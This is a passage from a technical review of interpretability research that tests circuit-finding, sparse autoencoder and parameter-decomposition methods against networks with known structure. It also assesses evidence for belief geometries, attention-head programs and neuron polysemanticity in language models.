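A researcher who finds a circuit in a trained network usually can't tell whether it is the right one, because several circuits may produce the same behavior. In a model built with a known circuit or list of features, the researcher can compare what they find with what was built in.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Instructions that change the value at each position separately become feed-forward layers, and instructions that select positions and average their values become attention heads.

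One program calculates what share of the tokens so far are x's. On the input `x a c x`, the first instruction marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer computes the marks and an attention head averages them. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the shares.

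Every part of such a network has a known purpose, but the network is very different from a trained one. The compiler gives each variable its own perpendicular dimensions, so there is no superposition, and it leaves out normalisation. Most of the weights and activations are exactly zero. An interpretability method could therefore do well on a compiled network for reasons that wouldn't carry over to a trained one.

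Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that counts x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original network's. The original network switches on one of several dimensions to mark where each token should go, while the compressed one seems to store the target position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, which defeats the purpose of compiling it. They recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

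### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new transformers to compute in the same way as a given program. Of their 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names.

The method uses activation patching during training. The researchers assign each step of the program to an attention head or feed-forward layer. They then replace one component's activation with its activation on another input, and do the same to the corresponding variable in the program. The loss penalises any difference between the model's output and the program's, so the component has to carry the same information as the variable.

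This leaves a loophole, which Gupta and colleagues illustrate with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three parts. Suppose the parts compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and the network outputs their sum. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Replacing the first part's value with its value for x = 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, also correct. But replacing the second part's value in the same way gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the output should stay at 5 because that part should have no role.

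Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap the activation of an unassigned component. Components outside the circuit often affected the output without the penalty but had little effect with it. The penalty applies to one component at a time, so it could miss two unassigned heads that compensate for each other. Unassigned components can also contribute a constant. Some affected the output when their activations were replaced with zeros instead of being swapped or averaged. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they consider replacement with zeros an unreliable test.

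The resulting weights are distributed much like ordinary trained weights. The group used 16 of the networks to compare five methods that search for circuits. Each method ranks the possible connections between components, and its score is the probability that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it judges a part of the network | Result |
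|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Changes the activation passing along a connection and checks the output | Best |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates that effect from gradients at several points | Not significantly different from ACDC |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections to switch off | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components to switch off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
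| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect from a single gradient | Poor |

*Circuit-discovery methods on 16 networks with known circuits.*

Gupta and colleagues found a significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference. They also conclude that the version with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a moderate difference.

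The way the researchers trained the networks may also have affected the ranking. They continued training until every swap gave the right answer, which left very small gradients, and they suggest that this hurt the methods that rely on gradients. ACDC instead intervenes on activations, much as the training did. It might therefore have less of an advantage on ordinary networks. These small networks are also easier to analyse than ordinary ones because each performs only one task.

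A full explanation includes both the circuit and the role of each component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reuses 84 of these circuits, with 163 labelled components, to test whether an AI agent can work out those roles when given the correct circuit.

### Recovering a known list of features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

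z = f(W_enc · x + b),  x′ = W_dec · z + b′,

where *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero. The entries are called *latents*, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent stands for. Training makes x′ as close to *x* as possible while few latents are active. Researchers hope that the directions will then match the features the network uses.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic vectors. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding about 20 of them, each multiplied by a random positive number. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

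The types differ mainly in how they keep *z* sparse. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for every vector, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per vector across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the vector from the first few latents alone, which tends to put common features first.

The group used two versions of the data. In one, every feature was active equally often. In the other, activation rates were long-tailed, as they seem to be in language models, and ranged from about 1 vector in 16 to 1 in 316,000.

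| SAE type | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

*Share of the 3,200 true features that each type of SAE recovered.*

*Explained variance* (the R² of the reconstruction), the usual measure of success, would not have revealed the failures. It was about 0.67 with equal rates for the three types that recovered almost nothing, and about 0.71 with long-tailed rates for all four types.

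A method can reconstruct a vector well without the right directions because it has 3,200 to choose from in only 100 dimensions. Among that many random directions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Choosing another direction to fit the remainder, and repeating this until there are 20, can rebuild most of the vector from directions unrelated to the ones used to make it.

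Long-tailed rates allow a simpler explanation. The most frequent 9% of the features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning only those. The SAEs did recover almost exclusively the most frequent features. By the same calculation, the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99% of activations, so TopK's result is better than it looks, unless a researcher cares about the rare features.

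Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. However, the number of active features in these data varies, typically between about 15 and 25, so TopK's limit is less realistic than BatchTopK's, which allows for this variation.

The group also tested SAEs on real language models, where the true features are unknown. They trained some SAEs while keeping parts of them at or near their random starting values. If the standard scores measure what an SAE has learned, these SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones. They scored about as well, with 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for finding labelled concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

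In one of these versions, each of the SAE's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This still allows up to 36% of the direction's squared length to be perpendicular to the starting direction. But the group also counted a feature as recovered at a similarity of 0.8, so by that standard every trained direction still matches the random one it started from.

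### Features with correlation and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and more complex dataset than the simple case of independent features in random directions. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent can't be active together. Some features also tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to the trees.

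Because the features are known, the benchmark can measure more than reconstruction:

- The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the match as good as possible overall. It is the average cosine similarity of the pairs.
- *Uniqueness* is the number of different features that the latents match best, divided by the number of latents. It is low if many latents duplicate one another.
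- *F1* measures how well a latent detects its feature. Suppose a feature is active in 100 vectors, and its latent is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.82.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to hold every feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained information that a linear function could read but the SAEs did not fully extract. Allowing more SAE latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision.

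Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions but had poor MCC and F1. An SAE of this type finds the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and then finds the best fit to the remainder, rather than computing all the latents at once. The same procedure can rebuild a vector from unrelated directions.

To test whether Matching Pursuit SAEs were using the overlap between features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. With more overlap, the other SAEs reconstructed the vectors less well, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even as their MCC and F1 fell. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have seen an improvement when the SAEs were recovering the features less accurately.

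Stronger correlation between features had a milder effect in the same direction, increasing explained variance and slightly reducing F1. Earlier work suggests this happens because an SAE can use one fewer latent by merging two features that usually occur together.

### Do the usual SAE scores track true quality?

Researchers can't calculate MCC or F1 for SAEs trained on a language model, so they compare them by indirect scores, many of them from the SAEBench suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recreated three of these scores on the synthetic data and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. It compared 35 trained SAEs of five types and one perfect SAE built from the true features.

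*Sparse probing* measures how well a few latents can identify a concept. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents most relevant to one concept and checks whether this damages a probe for that concept more than probes for related concepts. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It then measures how much removing the latents most associated with gender reduces the bias.

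| Score | Using few latents | Using many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16) | +0.55 | +0.82 |
| TPP (10 or 500) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to hold (10 or 500) | +0.42 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10 or 500) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

*Rank correlation between each score and MCC. A value of 1 means that the score puts the SAEs in the right order, and −1 means that it reverses the order. The sparse probing row uses concepts that combine features inside and outside the SAE's capacity.*

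Sparse probing was the most reliable, although it doesn't distinguish well between good SAEs and better ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, but their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had no relation to MCC. It correlated better with MCC on features that the SAE was too small to represent, where it shouldn't have correlated at all. SCR did better at that setting but still ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because a perfect SAE stores the unwanted feature in a single latent, so removing ten latents also removes nine unrelated ones.

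These results depend on the synthetic features being a fair model of real ones. Chanin also ran a test without synthetic features, training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, and calculating the scores repeatedly during training. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR fell as training continued. Either training makes SAEs worse or the two scores measure something other than quality, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores. The scores for automatic descriptions of latents and for editing a model's knowledge have not been checked on synthetic data in this way, because they need real language.

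### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the weights compute them. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights themselves into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the parts must add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. The paper measures simplicity roughly by the number of independent directions a part uses.

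The pentagon network is a convenient test because it uses each column of its weight matrix W only when the corresponding feature is active. Braun and colleagues therefore take its true mechanisms to be five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorization methods can find at most two parts, because W has only two rows.

The method estimates from gradients which parts matter for each input, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. It found the five columns but made them about 10% too short. It was also sensitive to its settings, especially the number of parts to keep, which nobody would know in advance for a real network.

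*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaces the gradient estimates with random ablation. It splits each weight matrix into many pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For every input, a small auxiliary network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output the same despite these changes and pushes the importances down.

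Ablating random combinations of pieces matters because pieces can cancel each other. Suppose the decomposition contained a useless piece M and another piece −M. Removing both would change nothing, but removing only one could ruin the output. Random ablation will sometimes remove only one, which exposes the pair.

| | Braun and colleagues | *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions: similarity of direction | 0.998 | 1.000 |
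| 5 features in 2 dimensions: relative length | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions: similarity of direction | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions: relative length | 0.935 | 1.010 |

*How closely the recovered parts matched the columns of W. A perfect result is 1.*

The newer method also worked on a harder version with an extra matrix between the two steps, which passes the hidden values on unchanged. For five features in two dimensions, the method should find five pieces for the features and two for the extra matrix, which every input needs. It found all seven, while the older method failed.

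### A known mechanism that turned out to be wrong

Another test network shows that structure treated as known can be uncertain. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that devotes each neuron to one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. They concluded that the inputs were sharing neurons, and expected a decomposition to have one part for each of the 100 functions.

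Both methods split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 parts. The older method also split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts, which Braun and colleagues counted as a success, but the newer one found a single block that every input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that the block is correct and that the earlier result came from a badly chosen setting. Because the right answer for the outgoing weights had been uncertain from the start, this network could not really test the methods on them.

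*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* then cast doubt on the network itself, reporting that its advantage came from an accident in the set-up. Each input is represented by a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Two such directions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.03, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs for all the others. The network can lower its loss by correcting these leaks, which is unrelated to computing the 100 functions. Its advantage grew with the amount of leakage and vanished when the researchers removed the leakage.

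The researchers had designed the task, chosen the architecture and trained the network themselves, but they still misunderstood what it was doing. The task did not determine the mechanism, just as the A/B process does not determine a network's weights. The pentagon is a safer test because it has few enough weights for anyone to inspect.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the group replaced the random ablations with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, for which there was no known answer to compare with. They say that the resulting parts are strong candidates for the true mechanisms if they meet the requirements, provided one first accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

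### When the test assumes the theory

The synthetic activations in both SAE studies are sums of fixed directions, one for each feature. SAEs are designed to find this structure. Because it is built into the data, the tests can provide evidence about how well SAEs recover it, but not about whether language models have it, which is disputed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that if an SAE fails when the theory is true by construction, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where the theory may also be false. The argument is good if the synthetic task isn't harder than the real one in some other way. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how rare they are, so the difficulty of the benchmark is partly a guess.

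A failure is also more informative when success is known to be possible. TopK's near-perfect score shows that it was possible for the 3,200 features with equal rates. The supervised probes in the larger benchmark are weaker evidence, because detecting a feature with labels is easier than discovering it without them. The SAEs there also have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they can reduce reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as the problem that better SAEs should solve.

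They also conclude that the weakness lies in the SAEs and how they are trained, not in the theory. This is true by design for the synthetic data. On a language model, an SAE could fail for both reasons, and the benchmark can't measure how much each contributes.

Success on the benchmark would not settle whether the theory is true either. The months of the year form a circle in some networks, and an SAE that recovered all 16,384 synthetic features might still split such a circle into arbitrary pieces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that their benchmark reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well at probing but poorly at reconstruction. This is some evidence that the synthetic data are realistic, but data with circles or other shapes might produce the same patterns. They suggest building synthetic data under rival theories and comparing how SAEs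 behave on each, which would test the theories as well as the SAEs.

Parameter decomposition has a more direct version of this problem. Braun and colleagues justify their choice of true mechanisms for the pentagon by noting that the five matrices add up to W, that each input needs few of them, and that each is simple. Their method optimises these same three properties. Recovering the matrices shows that the optimisation works, which was far from guaranteed, but it does not show that the three properties identify the mechanisms a network actually uses.

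Networks trained on a known process avoid some of this circularity. In the experiment with five hidden processes, for example, the researchers knew the variables, but training determined how the network stored them. Scoring what an SAE finds is still difficult, because the belief about a three-state process takes up two dimensions, and no particular pair of directions within them is the correct one to find.

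## Do mechanisms found on synthetic data also appear in models of natural language?

Suppose researchers find an induction head in a language model, much like the ones in small networks trained on Markov chains. They could be claiming any of three things:

- *Same component*: the language model has a head with the same attention pattern.
- *Same computation*: the head uses that pattern in the same way, for instance to average over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.
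- *Same cause*: the head formed because of the same data factor, such as frequent and reliable repeats.

Each claim needs its own evidence. An attention score supports only the claim about the component, because attention determines where information comes from but not what the head copies. Testing the claim about the computation requires ablation or patching, and testing the claim about the cause requires retraining on altered data. One claim can also be true without the others. Attention networks and Mamba learned different computations from the same lists of key-value pairs, so a shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared computation. Induction heads form on both new Markov chains and fixed word pairs with trigger tokens, so a shared component doesn't identify the cause.

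Induction heads have the best evidence of transfer. The comparison with OLMo-1B covered only the heads themselves, but the Pythia retraining experiments also provide evidence about what causes them to form, since removing highly repetitive natural text delayed their appearance.

### Searching for belief states in Gemma

A belief about three hidden states takes up two dimensions, so a single SAE latent is unlikely to represent it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) therefore searched for groups of latents that together trace out a triangle, or a similar shape with more corners. The SAE had 16,384 latents for the residual stream at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

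Levinson first grouped latents whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then ran the model on web text and, for each group, summed the contributions of only that group's latents at each token position, which gives one point per position. A small autoencoder was used to approximate every point as a mixture of a few corners. A triangle fitted 11 groups well, and a shape with four corners fitted two more.

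A triangle doesn't by itself show that the model represents beliefs, because three latents that are each active in a different kind of context also produce one, even if the model never represents a mixture of the three. If there is no mixture, the best single latent should predict the model's output as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson used linear regression to compare these two predictors on the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most, and tested points near the corners separately from points in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most.

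| Suggested meaning of the corners | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, function and specialised words | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| Function words, nouns and predicates | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| Simple, formal and instructional text | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
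| Highest value among three random groups | 22% | 0% | 0.358 |

*The five groups that passed at least one test. The middle columns give the share of the 50 tokens that position predicted better than the best single latent.*

The controls were groups of randomly chosen latents. Only three random groups had shapes good enough to pass the initial screening, compared with 13 real ones, and none of the three passed the prediction test. (A caption in the paper mentions one that did, but the results it describes show none.)

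This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only three controls, all five passes would fall on real groups 29% of the time even if random groups passed as often as real ones. The *p*-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, although they come from the same positions in the text. The comparison also favours the triangle, because a position in it consists of two free numbers and a single latent provides only one. Two ordinary features that each help predict the next token could pass without encoding any belief, so it would be fairer to compare the triangle with the best *pair* of latents.

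The controls also randomise the grouping but not the network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that SAEs, and even causal analyses, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the whole search on an untrained Gemma would test whether this search has the same problem.

Levinson also tried steering the model towards one corner by adding a direction to the residual stream. A second language model then judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The group for grammatical person had the highest score, and Levinson considers it the strongest case because it passed both kinds of test. But the other four groups were never tested by steering, because the judge could not reliably recognise their corners even in ordinary text. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner either, so the effect in the group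 for grammatical person is between first and third person.

Levinson checked the method on a small transformer trained on synthetic data from five hidden processes at once, three of them Mess3 processes. The method found a separate group of latents for each process, and these groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61. That figure comes from the best of many settings. The search is harder in Gemma because there are no known beliefs to use in choosing the best setting.

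Even if the triangles are real, they would show only that the language model has a similar component. In Mess3, each token moves the belief by a fixed rule that researchers can calculate. For web text, nobody knows the hidden states or the rule, so Levinson could not check whether the points move as Bayes' rule requires. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and says the work still lacks datasets whose hidden variable can be verified.

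### Replacing attention patterns with short programs

The positional and matching rules of a statistical induction head fit in a few lines of code. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, asked how many attention heads in language models have patterns this easy to write down. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of each head's attention on simple children's stories, and it wrote a Python program to predict the pattern from the text alone. Claude then revised each program once after seeing where the program had done well and badly. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 to produce.

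Their score divides the overlap between the real and predicted attention by the total area the two cover:

score = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is the real attention weight, Â is the predicted one, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. If a head divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 0.6 to 0.4, the score is (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67.

For each head, the group chose the best program from the whole library. The average score was 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 0.61 and 0.67 for the first two. A score of 0.69 means the program puts about 18% of the attention in the wrong place. The best program for a head was nearly always one that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads evidently follow similar rules, so a program's success on one head is weak evidence that it describes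 something specific to that head.

The group next replaced the real attention weights with the programs' predictions while the model ran, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on average, which adds about 0.15 to the loss. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing 30–40% of the heads made no significant difference. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

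Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of the heads. Their own benchmark results make this doubtful, because deleting the same heads did about as little damage as replacing them, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute often puts most of its weight on the first token, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Such heads are easy to predict and can be removed with little effect, and Hayes and colleagues believe they make up much of the set that the programs match best.

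Perplexity gives better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, this was true once more than about a quarter of the heads were replaced. The programs must therefore capture something that the model uses. However, they replace only half of what a head does, because the head's own matrices still determine what it copies.

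BERT's heads were the hardest to match, and most of them had low scores. BERT reads text in both directions, so its heads have more places to attend to. In GPT-2, the early layers were generally harder to match than the later ones, which is a little surprising because the first layer contains the simplest head in the Markov-chain experiments. In Llama-3B, poorly matched heads were scattered through all the layers.

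This study tests whether attention patterns follow short rules, but not whether they follow the rules found in synthetic experiments. It also provides no evidence about causes, because none of the models were retrained.

### How far n-gram rules go

An older approach compares only predictions, not components. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) builds a set of rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard each of these tokens, then counts which tokens followed the resulting pattern in the training text. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule counts the tokens that followed that exact phrase, and another counts those that followed "the", any one token and then "dog".

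Nguyen looked for the rule whose output was most similar to each prediction of a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories. The model's most likely token matched that rule's in 79% of cases, compared with 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest matching context available, agreed with the first model only 57% of the time.

The difference between 57% and 79% is partly due to choosing the rule after seeing the model's answer. With seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules, and one of them will often be close to that answer by chance. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, because nothing predicts which rule will fit next.

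The order of learning is more informative, because it resembles the stages that Edelman and colleagues saw on Markov chains, from single-token counts to longer contexts. Early in training, the model's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven.

However, a statistical induction head counts what followed earlier occurrences of the same context *in the current sequence*, whereas Nguyen's rules use counts from the training data, which the model must have stored in its weights. Two networks can therefore go through similar stages with different mechanisms, perhaps because short contexts are easier to learn from in both cases.

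Later work followed these stages in more models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions during training with word frequency, n-gram probabilities and semantic similarity. The correlation with n-gram probabilities changes differently over training for each n-gram length. The paper also notes that much of the apparent effect of semantic similarity may come from word frequency, because rarer words tend to have lower similarity scores. A researcher could vary frequency and similarity separately in synthetic data.

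### Do neurons in language models mix unrelated features?

The toy account of superposition predicts that when sparse features outnumber neurons, neurons will mix unrelated features. In the network that computed 100 absolute values with 40 neurons, the neurons mixed features heavily once the features were rare enough. Language models plausibly have far more features than neurons, so their neurons should also mix features heavily.

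Recent studies find much less mixing than that. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

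Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that start with one concept and expand to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the inputs that activate it most strongly would look arbitrary to someone who had not followed its training.

Shone and Dunlap found an even lower rate of mixing, but they used a stricter criterion, counting a neuron as mixed only if it adds two unrelated concepts at the same time. The mixed neurons in the absolute-value network would count as mixed by this criterion too, since they add to the outputs for two unrelated features whenever they are active. The difference in definitions therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the toy model. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,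 but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Information can therefore be spread over many neurons without being mixed with unrelated information.

One likely reason for the difference is the toy data. Most of the toy features were independent, so a network with too few neurons had no related features to group together. Cammarata trained image models over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The toy model did something similar when it merged features that always occurred together. If this is right, the toy model describes reasonably well what networks do with unrelated features, but natural data contain fewer of them.

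The pentagon network has no neurons in its hidden layer, so it is a better model of the residual stream than of MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression more. Evidence of readable neurons therefore doesn't count against this version of the theory.

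Researchers also disagree about how much readable neurons simplify a model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one dominant role but some have mixed roles. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation in terms of neurons could therefore be accurate at every step but far too long for anyone to read.

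Particular behaviours can involve a manageable number of neurons. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. Neurons also have practical uses that don't require a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons selected without any training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

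### The case for and against small experiments

The best argument for small synthetic experiments is that their hypotheses are precise enough to be proven wrong. Shai and colleagues could draw the Mess3 fractal before training a network, so finding a different shape would have counted against their hypothesis. Levinson had to find shapes in Gemma first and then ask a language model what their corners meant, so that interpretation is much harder to prove wrong. Nguyen's method has the same weakness because it chooses a rule after each prediction.

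The other advantage is the ability to retrain models, which the claim about causes depends on. Aoyama and colleagues could train 60 small networks on word pairs, but nobody can retrain a model the size of Gemma-2-9B for every data factor of interest. Studies of language models that are already trained, including all the work on neurons above, can establish what a component does but can only suggest why it formed.

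However, synthetic data contain few interacting factors. In Reddy's experiments, the number, variation and frequencies of the classes could change whether the model formed an induction head or memorised the classes. Natural text has all of these factors and many more, so a small experiment may correctly identify what favours each outcome and still not predict which will occur in a language model.

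The networks are also tiny. In a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, both heads are essential to the circuit, but Hayes and colleagues could delete many of GPT-2's heads with little effect on the benchmarks. A mechanism that one head carries out in a small network may be spread over several in a large one, or run alongside alternatives that the small network had no room for. However, Aoyama and colleagues found that network size doesn't affect when induction heads emerge.

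The most serious objection is that the experimenter chooses the structure. Someone who trains on a three-state process will find a triangle if the network learns the task well, and may then build a tool that looks for triangles in language models. The superposition experiments influenced the field in a similar way. Their independent features made mixed neurons look almost inevitable, and for several years many researchers looked for features with SAEs instead of examining the neurons.

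Using partly natural data reduces this problem. Prieto and colleagues knew every feature in their Wikipedia data but did not choose how those features were related.
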